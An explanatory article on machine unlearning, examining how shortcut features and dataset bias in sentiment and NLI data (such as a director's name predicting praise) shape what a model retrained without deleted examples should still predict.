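# How shortcut features and dataset bias affect the unlearning of specific training examples

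## Removing training examples and learning from shortcuts: the basic ideas

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Suppose a company has a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Of the 10,000 reviews in its training data, 1,000 mention the director Steven Spielberg, and 950 of those are positive. A user who wrote 100 of the Spielberg reviews (95 positive, 5 negative) asks the company to delete them. The company has to delete these reviews from its database and remove their influence from the model, while the other 900 Spielberg reviews remain in the training data.

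The figures in this example are invented, but a real classifier has shown the same pattern. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple word-counting classifier to 10,662 sentences from film reviews. The name "spielberg" got a large positive weight, as did "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", although the name expresses no opinion. The name is a shortcut feature, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. In the invented example, a model trained on only the 900 remaining reviews would still learn the shortcut, so it is not obvious what removing the other 100 should change in the model.

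### What counts as removal

The 100 reviews are the forget set, the training examples whose influence the company wants to remove. The other 9,900 reviews, with and without Spielberg, are the retain set. The retrained model is a new classifier trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It is the standard for judging every method that takes less computation.

Write $D$ for the full training data, $F$ for the forget set and $A$ for the training procedure. The original model is then $A(D)$ and the retrained model is $A(D \setminus F)$. An unlearning method $U$ takes the original model and the forget set, and often the retain set too, and returns a new model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the goal as

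$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(U(A(D), F)),\ \mathcal{L}(A(D \setminus F))\big) \le \tau.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over the models a procedure can produce, Dist is a chosen measure of distance, and $\tau$ is the largest distance allowed. The distance can compare the models' parameters or their behaviour.

The formula compares distributions because training is random. Each run starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, so two runs on the same 9,900 reviews give slightly different classifiers, which might disagree on whether a lukewarm review is positive. Since retraining can produce many different models, the most a method can do is match the distribution of models that retraining would produce.

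Exact unlearning means that the two distributions are identical. Approximate unlearning changes the existing model so that it resembles the retrained one, at lower cost, and accepts some gap. A popular way to measure the gap comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much one person's data can affect a result. As Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set it out, the following must hold for every set $B$ of possible models:

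$$\Pr[U(A(D),F,D) \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in B] + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and suppose that 20% of retrained models call a particular deleted review negative. Then between about 17% and 23% of unlearned models must do so. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning.

For neural networks, the only known route to exact unlearning is to retrain all or part of the model, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on the first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS conference. Partial retraining needs preparation, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the usual scheme in *SoK*. The owner splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers, so deleting an example means retraining only the model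 whose shard held it. This works well for one review, but if 100 reviews are scattered at random over ten shards, the owner will almost certainly have to retrain all ten models.

Researchers therefore often use approximate methods, and two are especially common. Relabelling trains the model further on the forget set with random, flipped or otherwise changed labels, which are meant to overwrite what the model learned from the old ones. The 95 favourable Spielberg reviews, for example, might be relabelled as negative. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set. It tends to damage what the model learned from other data, so many researchers use descent-ascent, which combines it with ordinary training on the retain set.

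Neither method normally comes with a proof. $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantees exist for convex models, whose error has no false minima where training can get stuck, and for some neural networks trained under special conditions. Otherwise, as *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes, most work uses experiments to check whether a method meets the definition. Most of what is known about approximate unlearning therefore depends on how good those tests are.

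Under this definition, a model may still classify the deleted reviews correctly. Any competent classifier will give a positive label to a review that calls a film wonderful three times, whether or not that review was in its training data. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the aim as removing only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set. Conversely, Yoon and colleagues argue that failure on the forget set is not evidence of removal, because a model can learn to withhold or garble its answers while the data still influences it.

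The right result also depends on the retained data. The retrained model will rely on Spielberg's name almost as heavily as before, because 900 other reviews in the retain set mention it. If the user's 100 reviews had been the only ones to mention it, the retrained model would have learned nothing about the name. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves more generally that, for some learning methods, different datasets can produce the same trained model yet require very different models once the same examples are removed. An unlearning method given only the model and the forget set cannot distinguish these cases.

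Sometimes a model retrained without the forget set learns a feature that the original model did not. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) analyses a small mathematical model with one shortcut and one more complex feature. The complex feature agrees with the label on the retain set but is reversed on the forget set. Retraining without the forget set makes the shortcut negligible and brings out the complex feature, so erasing what the original model learned would not be enough to reproduce the retrained model.

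### Examples, classes and features

The Spielberg request concerns individual examples. Researchers also use the word "unlearning" for forgetting a whole class, which means removing every example with a certain label, and for forgetting a feature, which means keeping the examples but making the model stop using some part of their content. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving to outsiders that unlearning took place, treats the three as separate levels. Results for one do not carry over to another, because success means something different for each.

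Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, retrained image classifiers without one class on three datasets, and each time the retrained model scored 0% on the missing class. This is expected, because a classifier isn't trained to give a label that never occurs in its training data. A model retrained without the 100 reviews, however, may well get most of them right. Pushing accuracy on the forget set to zero would therefore go much too far for the reviews, although it is the right result for a whole class.

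Removing a feature has a different goal from removing examples. The natural reference for forgetting the feature "Spielberg" is a model trained on all 10,000 reviews with the name blanked out, which ignores the name. After the user's 100 reviews are deleted, however, the name should keep most of its influence on predictions. A classifier that no longer reacts to "Spielberg" is therefore a success for feature removal but an error for example removal. Methods for removing single data points also do not transfer easily to features. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) proposed a separate method because they did not scale to larger groups of features and labels.

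Which job is right depends on why someone wants the removal. The best-known reason is privacy law. The EU's data protection regulation includes a "right to be forgotten", and California gives its residents deletion rights. Both apply to particular records, so the job is to remove individual examples. The job is the same for faulty labels if the owner has a list of them. Poisoned data, which an attacker has planted to corrupt the model, are harder to deal with because the owner has often found only some of them but wants to remove the effect of all of them. Triantafillou and colleagues regard this as a different problem from removing the influence of given examples, which they suggest calling "untraining". They cite experiments by Goel and colleagues in which methods that worked when the owner knew all the corrupted data failed catastrophically when the owner knew only some of it.

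All this limits how far the results of the image studies apply to the film reviews. Kwon and colleagues ran the most direct tests of unlearning under strong bias, but they removed whole classes. That can't be done with a sentiment classifier that has only two labels, because it would no longer classify sentiment if it forgot "positive".

### Shortcuts and dataset bias

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut feature as one that helps on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Their best-known example is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but misses them on a beach. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that there is still no single agreed formal definition. For text, Wang and Culotta test a word by finding a very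 similar sentence without it and checking whether the label changes. For example, a phrase close to "under the direction of Spielberg" appears in another sentence with "Kevin" in place of "Spielberg", and the label is still positive, which suggests that the director's name was not what made the original sentence positive.

Dataset bias is the association between a shortcut feature and a label in the data. One measure of it is how often the two agree, which is 95% of the time in the invented Spielberg reviews. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the extreme case as $H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0$, meaning that knowing the shortcut attribute $a_b$ leaves almost no uncertainty about the label $y$.

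A bias-aligned example is one whose shortcut feature points to its correct label, such as a favourable Spielberg review. In a bias-conflicting example, such as a hostile Spielberg review, the shortcut points to the wrong label. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) uses an equivalent pair of images, a frog in a swamp (bias-aligned) and a frog on a beach (bias-conflicting). Every photograph has some background, so researchers can sort all the images into one group or the other, but 9,000 of the 10,000 reviews do not mention Spielberg and so belong to neither group for that cue.

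A model does not always learn the bias in its training data. Nam and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits so that each digit nearly always had its own colour. Classifiers trained to identify the digit got about 50% right on a balanced test set, compared with 96% after training on unbiased data. Classifiers trained to identify the colour lost almost no accuracy, although the association was just as strong. Their explanation is that colour is easier to learn than shape, and that a cue does harm only when it is easier to learn than the real task. For a text classifier, a single name is about as easy to learn as any cue.

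### Harder to remove, or harder to see?

Does a cue shared by the forget set and the retain set make the forget-set examples harder to remove, or does it only make their removal harder to detect?

Besides accuracy, two tests can help check whether unlearning worked. Membership inference uses a model's outputs, such as its confidence or error, to guess whether an example was in the training data. Unlearning passes if this method cannot distinguish deleted reviews from reviews that were never in the training data. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal representations to see what information they still hold. A successful probe doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning failed. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) points out that a new classifier may recognise a forgotten class from a model's released features, even if the model was retrained without that class.

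There is decent evidence for the "harder to remove" claim. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures hardness as the dot product $\kappa = g_r \cdot g_f$, where $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients for the forget set and the retain set, the directions in weight space that raise the model's error on each set fastest. When $\kappa$ is large, the two directions nearly coincide, and a small step that raises the error on the forget set by the required amount also raises it on the retain set. In the Spielberg example, weakening the link between the name and praise for the 100 reviews also weakens it for the other 900.

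Their experiments support this. When three-quarters of each forget set was drawn at random from the rest of an image dataset, only their algorithm made real progress on either goal without hurting the other. On a question-answering task with a language model, $\kappa$ rose from 0.00040 to 0.00061 when the retain set contained paraphrases of the forget set. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) reports similar damage. When several methods were used to unlearn the class "aquarium fish", accuracy fell most noticeably on the four other kinds of fish.

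But Chen and colleagues measure forgetting mainly by how much the error on the forget set rises. If a model can learn the same thing from the retain set, retraining without the forget set would hardly raise that error either, so part of the difficulty they measure comes from trying to raise the error more than unlearning should.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, avoid that problem by scoring each unlearned image classifier on how closely its accuracy matches the retrained model's on the forget, retain and test sets. Every method still did worse when the forget and retain sets lay close together in the model's internal representations, and relabelling did very badly. The difficulty therefore does not come only from how unlearning is measured.

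The same study contains a result that pulls the other way. It uses the memorisation score of a training example $i$ with content $x_i$ and label $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

An example's memorisation score is the chance that a model gets it right after training on it, minus the chance that a model gets it right without training on it. When the scores in a forget set are low, the original model already behaves much like one retrained without that set, and Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the original model unchanged could be acceptable. Relabelling did worse because it lowered accuracy on these examples below the retrained model's. An example can be both little memorised and close to the retain set, so the two findings can apply to the same data.

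The 95 favourable Spielberg reviews probably fall into that overlap. The original and retrained models would both classify most of them as positive, so accuracy on the forget set would be about the same whether the company had removed the reviews properly or left the model unchanged. In the 5 hostile reviews, the name is associated with the wrong label, so the original model may have had to memorise them, and the retrained model would get them wrong more often. This is a prediction from image experiments that did not vary a shortcut, not a finding about sentiment classifiers. If it holds, an average over all 100 reviews will mostly hide the few on which removal makes a visible difference.

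## Where shortcut features in sentiment and other classification data come from

The 95% link between Spielberg's name and praise is invented, but similar links arise unplanned in real data. Some come from how the texts were chosen, and others from the habits of the people who wrote or labeled them.

### Which texts end up in the data

Critics have liked many of Spielberg's films, so a random collection of film reviews will contain more praise than criticism near his name. A name can also count against a film. In the classifier that Wang and Culotta trained on film-review sentences, "seagal", the surname of an action-film actor, counted more heavily against a film than the word "failure" did.

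Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, attribute some shortcut features to confounding, where a common cause affects both the words and the label. Their example is a search engine that returns favourable reviews for famous films. A dataset built from its results would link the title "Titanic" to praise, although replacing the title in a review would not change the review's sentiment.

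Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, puts the same idea into a small model. Every review is about pizza or sushi and is positive or negative. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and the other two combinations each have probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. It follows that

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the food doesn't predict the opinion, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ the link is as strong as the one in the Spielberg reviews. $\alpha$ describes this group of reviewers, not the English language. For reviewers who prefer sushi, it would have the opposite sign, and a classifier that had learned to rely on "pizza" would do badly on their reviews.

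Collecting more reviews does not remove a word's correlation with a label if the collection process is biased. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models this bias with a collector who draws texts from a pool in which a word appears equally often with both labels. Whenever the word appears in a negative text, the collector discards that text with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the remaining texts with the word, the positive share is $1/(2-r)$. This share does not depend on the size of the dataset, and it reaches 95% when $r \approx 0.95$.

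Wang and Culotta had two annotators sort a sample of the words with the largest weights in their classifiers into spurious and genuine. The annotators judged 90 words spurious and 174 genuine in the film reviews, and 119 spurious and 100 genuine in reviews of Kindle books. They agreed on about 96% of the words, so people seem able to recognise this kind of shortcut when they look at one word at a time.

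Wang and Culotta then removed suspected shortcut words from the classifiers step by step and measured AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive sentence above a random negative one. On bias-conflicting sentences, AUC rose by up to 20% for films and 30% for books. On bias-aligned sentences it fell by about 20%, and because these were more numerous, overall performance fell too. Such shortcuts improve accuracy on ordinary test data, so ordinary training does not penalize them.

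### Editing reviews to expose the cues

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tested sentiment classifiers more directly. They took 2,500 reviews from the film website IMDb, half positive and half negative. Crowd workers rewrote each review to reverse its opinion and were told to make no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10.

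The workers left words such as "romantic" and "horror" in place because they had no bearing on the opinion. In the original reviews, "romantic" was associated with praise and "horror" with criticism, so changing the label while keeping these words in effect turned bias-aligned reviews into bias-conflicting ones.

The table shows the percentage of reviews that three kinds of model classified correctly. The support vector machine is a simple classifier based on word counts, the LSTM reads the words in order, and BERT is a language model from 2018 that had already learned from a large body of text. The first two columns of results are for models trained on about 1,700 original reviews, and the last two are for models trained on both those reviews and their edited versions.

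| Model | Originals only: original test reviews | Originals only: edited test reviews | Both: original test reviews | Both: edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0 | 51.0 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

The support vector machine did no better than guessing on the edited reviews, while BERT lost only about five points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have helped BERT, because the same spurious patterns might not have held in the larger body of text used for pretraining.

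Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, though. The workers often reversed an opinion with sarcasm or a hedge, such as saying that a film's world is "supposed to be" fantastic, and a classifier trained on ordinary reviews may not have seen many examples of these. Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem in another task when they tested a language model, RoBERTa-large, on sentence pairs that share most of their words but where the first does not imply the second. The model got 94% of such pairs right when they came from the same dataset as its training data, and 56% when they came from a test set built to be difficult. Much of that gap may come from unfamiliar grammar.

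In another experiment that isolates the cues better, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the passages that the workers had edited and trained new models on the remaining text, which was compatible with either opinion. The support vector machine classified 57.8% of intact original reviews correctly and the LSTM 60.2%, while BERT, at 49.2%, was slightly worse than guessing. So the leftover words carry some information about the label, but on average not much, and a cue as strong as the invented Spielberg one would be unusual.

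### Concepts that go with a label

A shortcut can be a whole concept rather than a single word. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied concepts such as food in restaurant reviews and music in film reviews. The food concept includes mentions of salsa, burgers or a Thai steak. If most training reviews about food are positive, a model may learn to predict a positive label even for a review of a dish that never appeared in its training data.

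They used ChatGPT to mark which reviews contained each concept. On one concept for which human labels existed, it agreed with them 90.4% of the time. For reviews with two labels, they measured a model's reliance on a concept $c$ by

$$\mathrm{Bias@C} = \Delta_{\text{positive}} - \Delta_{\text{negative}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the model's accuracy on reviews with that label that mention the concept, minus its accuracy on reviews with the same label that do not. Suppose that mentioning music makes a model 6 points more accurate on positive reviews and 6 points less accurate on negative ones. Bias@C is then 12, yet accuracy on an equal mix of the two has not changed. Ordinary accuracy can therefore miss a shortcut completely.

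DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, came close to this case after training on about 15,000 unaltered IMDb reviews. Its Bias@C for music was 12.07, although its accuracy on reviews with and without this concept differed by less than three points. The figure was 2.51 for comedy and almost zero for price in Yelp restaurant reviews. Standard datasets contain some strong concept shortcuts, but many frequent concepts are nearly harmless.

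Zhou and colleagues also deliberately strengthened the bias. Among the reviews that mentioned a concept, they kept only those with the more common label. Bias@C for food then rose from −0.71 to 14.94 in one set of restaurant reviews, although Bias@C for music fell to 8.25. Across all the sentiment datasets, average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 74.3% on texts with the concept and from 78.1% to 76.6% on texts without it.

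Blanking out the words most typical of a concept did not reliably remove the shortcut. Blanking out the ten words most closely tied to music lowered Bias@C from 12.07 to 8.28, but doing the same for colour in shoe reviews raised it from 1.38 to 5.94. This complicates unlearning because a company can find every remaining review that names Spielberg with a text search, but can't so easily list every one that touches on music, so it will know less about what the model can still learn from the retain set.

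### Habits of the people who write the data

Film reviewers write for their own purposes, but in many other datasets paid workers write the texts to order, and their writing habits create patterns in the data. The best-known case is natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for one new sentence of each kind.

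Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the second sentences alone. It got 67.0% right, even though the task should be impossible without the first sentence. Always choosing the most common label would have got 34.3% right. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, the classifier got between 52% and 54%, against a baseline of about 35%.

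Much of this comes from shortcuts the workers took. To contradict a caption, many added a negation such as "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" also signaled contradiction, probably because so many photos showed dogs. For a neutral sentence, workers often added a purpose or a cause, so neutral sentences tended to be longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. The sample sentence they gave for "follows from the first" replaced two dogs in a field with "animals outdoors", and both words turned out to be strong cues for that label.

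Models that saw both sentences relied on the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether their one-sentence classifier answered correctly. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on the examples that classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The rest may also be harder for other reasons, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the cues.

Data written by language models instead of the workers has the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the one-sentence test on such data, and its classifiers again did far better than always guessing the most common label. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on another model's sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences share some patterns.

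Editing also leaves traces in reviews. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, BERT could tell the workers' edited versions from the originals 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Is every telling word a shortcut?

A word isn't a shortcut just because it correlates strongly with a label. "Excellent" predicts a positive review, as "Spielberg" does, but no one would want a classifier to ignore "excellent".

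Gardner and colleagues disagree, at least for tasks meant to test whether a machine understands language. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature is informative about the label, so with two labels $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every word $x_i$. Even "amazing" should be uninformative on this view, because a competent reader knows that it can appear in a sarcastic review or after "not". They concede that the word helps if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately.

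The definition gives a test for single words. If a word occurs $n$ times, a share $\hat p$ of those times with a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without any link, the test computes

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

For the 1,000 Spielberg reviews, $\hat p = 0.95$ and $p_0 = 0.5$, so $z \approx 28$. With a vocabulary of 28,000 words, as in SNLI, and a strict correction for testing that many words at once, a $z$ above about 5 counts as a real link. After the company deletes the user's 100 reviews, $z$ is still 27.

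Common words can pass the test with much weaker links to a label. A word that appears in 2,500 reviews reaches the threshold when just 55% of them are positive. In SNLI, even "for" and "to" stood out as signs of the neutral label. Such small imbalances also seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a language model trained on SNLI, and compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ for each label with the 50 lowest. On average, the high-scoring words raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the effect in full sentences could differ.

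However, neither this test nor any other that only counts words and labels can distinguish "excellent" from "Spielberg". Eisenstein argues that the difference lies in what happens when someone changes the text. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the opinion, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Knowing this requires some understanding of the task, and he concludes that any useful definition of a spurious cue does too.

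Joshi and colleagues express the idea as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a word with another would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, since it makes a sentence negative only in combination with other words. The two kinds of cue need different treatment, because when Joshi and colleagues removed cues from a model's internal representations, this worked for irrelevant cues but did serious damage for necessary ones.

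Treating every correlation as a flaw also has a practical problem. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a toy training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, but a model could still memorise the pairs and then fail on "not very good". One could then balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on, but if every combination were balanced, there would be nothing left to learn.

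The causal view is more useful for judging unlearning because it distinguishes a method that removes a shortcut from one that breaks the classifier by making it stop using the word "excellent". Gardner and colleagues' test is still a good way to find candidate shortcuts, but a person has to review them.

### Why models learn easy cues first

A correlation in the data makes a shortcut available, but it doesn't explain why a model would learn the shortcut instead of the real task. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Shape and position predicted the label equally well, and the network learned position. When the positions changed, its accuracy fell to chance.

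How easy a cue is to learn depends on the model. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used position in this way. The training objective also matters, because the usual measure of error puts little pressure on a network to learn more once a simple cue predicts the labels well.

Nam and colleagues saw this preference develop during training on biased images. When the shortcut was easier than the task, the error on bias-aligned examples quickly fell towards zero. The error on bias-conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only once the network had nearly solved the bias-aligned ones. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) describes a more general pattern, in which a simple, almost linear rule accounts for much of a network's early progress. Later training adds more complex rules and tends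 to keep the simple one.

In extreme cases, networks never learn the complex rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used artificial data in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance. Scrambling all the complex ones did not affect accuracy, so the networks had ignored them, although any one of them would have been a useful backup.

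*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network can learn a shortcut instead of the real rule. Each input is made of $d$ numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is $y = -x_1x_2$, so it depends on whether the first two numbers differ, and neither number alone helps predict it. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is very small, a two-layer network trained in the standard way ends up almost always right on bias-aligned examples and almost always wrong on bias-conflicting ones, even with roughly as much data as it would need to learn the real rule without the shortcut.

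Examples that a model already gets right have little influence on further training. With binary cross-entropy loss, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. Once the shortcut has made the model confident about nearly all the examples, further training does little to push it towards the real rule.

Exceptions are less rare among the Spielberg reviews. Suppose a model judges all 1,000 by the name alone and gives each a 95% chance of being positive. The favourable reviews pull with a total strength of $950 \times 0.05 = 47.5$ and the hostile ones with $50 \times 0.95 = 47.5$, so the weight on the name stops changing. But each hostile review now pulls 19 times as hard as a favourable one. Anything else the model learns about these reviews will come disproportionately from the 50 exceptions, either by noticing other words or by memorising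 the reviews. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence for something similar. When they kept $\lambda$ fixed instead of letting it shrink as $d$ grew, the network eventually learned the real rule and kept the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

Sentiment is a milder case than these artificial problems because the real task also has easy cues. "Wonderful" is no harder to learn than "Spielberg", so a classifier will probably learn both early and combine them. The name should matter most when the opinion is hard to detect, as in a sarcastic review or one with few opinion words. Training may also lead the model to represent the two kinds of word similarly. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that spurious correlations cause unrelated words to cluster together in a model's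 internal representations.

### Two standard datasets

Researchers often use Waterbirds to study shortcuts under controlled conditions. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut. Of the 4,795 training images, 4,555 are bias-aligned (3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water) and 240 are bias-conflicting (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land). A model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly, the same share as in the Spielberg reviews.

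CivilComments, the usual counterpart for text, contains roughly 450,000 comments from news websites, and the task is to decide whether a comment is toxic. Annotators also marked whether each comment mentions certain groups, and the common version of the dataset uses eight: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. These mentions are the shortcut, because some of the groups are mentioned more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. This is partly because such groups are frequent targets of harassment, as Wang and Culotta note of toxicity data in general.

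The strength of the shortcut in Waterbirds was a design choice, whereas the shortcut in CivilComments came with the data and is much weaker. A comment that mentions any of the eight groups is more likely to be toxic than one that doesn't, but most comments that mention them are not toxic. The percentage of agreement between cue and label describes Waterbirds well but would be misleading for CivilComments, where it makes more sense to compare how often comments are toxic with and without a mention. For both datasets, researchers usually report a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, because the average hides failures on small groups.

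### Older and newer models

The sentiment results above come from models that are several generations old. The newest that Zhou and colleagues tested were LLaMA 2, which they fine-tuned on reviews, and GPT-3.5, which they prompted with eight labelled examples. LLaMA 2 showed patterns similar to DistilBERT's. When every example containing a concept had the same label, GPT-3.5's answers usually shifted toward that label, but the effect was small, and average accuracy on texts with the concept fell from 76.8% to 76.4%.

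Newer work is more informative about the data than about the strongest models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the top signs of contradiction for a model that sees only the second sentence, as expected, since the dataset has not changed. A training method designed to reduce reliance on such cues improved accuracy on SNLI by just 0.2 percentage points, but an ordinary test set contains the same cues, so it cannot show much of the benefit.

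These results are hard to extrapolate to the language models of late 2026. BERT's small losses on the edited reviews suggest that broad pretraining protects a model against crude cues, but Schwartz and Stanovsky point to evidence that larger models exploit spurious correlations more, including subtler ones. Both could be true, in which case a newer classifier might ignore Spielberg's name but still learn a pattern in the same reviews that no one has checked for.

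## What a model retrained without the forget set still predicts

A model retrained after a deletion can still learn any shortcut that the remaining reviews contain. In the simplest case, counting those reviews is enough to predict how strongly the model will rely on the shortcut.

### Counting the reviews that remain

Suppose that 1,000 of the company's 10,000 reviews mention the Oscars, a slightly weaker cue than Spielberg's name, and that 900 of those 1,000 are positive. A classifier whose only input is whether a review contains this word learns to give each of the 1,000 a 90% chance of being positive. At that value, the positive reviews push the prediction up as much as the negative reviews push it down.

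If the company deletes $a$ positive and $b$ negative Oscar reviews, the retrained classifier predicts "positive" with probability

$$p' = \frac{900 - a}{1000 - a - b}.$$

| Deleted Oscar reviews | Positive reviews left | Retrained prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| 90 positive, 10 negative | 810 of 900 | 90% |
| 80 negative | 900 of 920 | 97.8% |
| 850 positive | 50 of 150 | 33% |

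The retrained model's prediction changes only if the deleted reviews have a different mix of opinions from the rest. When most of the reviewers who ask for deletion are hostile, the shortcut gets stronger, and a correct unlearning method has to strengthen it too. In the last row, the word counts against a film instead of for it.

Average accuracy can hide such shifts. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) deleted data from either minority or majority subgroups only, and the retrained models' test accuracy varied by at most one percentage point as the amount of deleted data changed. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) found performance changes of less than 5% after deletions from a single group.

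The counts behind the 90% also cannot be recovered from the prediction alone. Suppose a second company has only 100 Oscar reviews, 90 of them positive, so its classifier makes the same prediction. Both companies then delete the same 85 positive reviews. The first classifier should now predict 89% (815 of 915) and the second 33% (5 of 15), but a method that receives only the model and the 85 reviews cannot distinguish the two cases. Radić and colleagues analyse this problem more generally. For a simple learner that finds the cut-off between two classes, they prove that handling any request to delete up to $m$ examples requires storing on the order of $m$ times as much information about the data as ordinary training keeps.

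Most real classifiers also penalise large weights, which makes the amount of data matter as well as the mix. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, derive the exact weight for a linear classifier in which a cue always agrees with the label and does not overlap with other features. If $n_c$ of the $n$ training examples contain the cue and the penalty has strength $\lambda$, the weight $w$ solves

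$$w e^{w} = \frac{n_c}{\lambda n}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$ and the cue in 1,000 of 10,000 reviews, $w$ is 1.75. If the company deletes 100 of those 1,000 reviews, the retrained weight is 1.69, so the correct change is a reduction of about 3%.

Counting can still go badly wrong, because it ignores every other feature. In the mathematical model of *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, the shortcut agrees with the label in every example, so counting predicts no change, yet retraining makes the shortcut negligible. This happens because the forget set, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, reverses a second feature. That feature's strength is $\varepsilon$ on the retain set and $1-\varepsilon$ on the forget set, so in the full data the two contributions cancel:

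$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon - \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon) = 0.$$

The second feature therefore doesn't help the original model. Once the forget set is removed, nothing cancels that feature, however small $\varepsilon$ was. Such an exact cancellation is unlikely in a collection of film reviews, but the example shows that small deletions aren't guaranteed to leave shortcuts unchanged. When the same study removed 20% of the training data in experiments with real images, retraining also weakened some features and brought out others.

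### What the model learned from one review

A real classifier takes the whole review as input and may memorize details of it. Suppose the original model is 99% confident that a deleted Oscar review is positive, and the retrained model is 90% confident. Only the nine-point difference came from training on the deleted data. The remaining reviews account for the other 90 points, so a method that pushes confidence down to 50% has removed too much.

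The gap can be much larger for a hostile Oscar review. The original model might give "negative" a 95% probability because it memorised the text, while the retrained model follows the cue and gives it only 15%. Unlearning should then lower the original model's probability by 80 percentage points.

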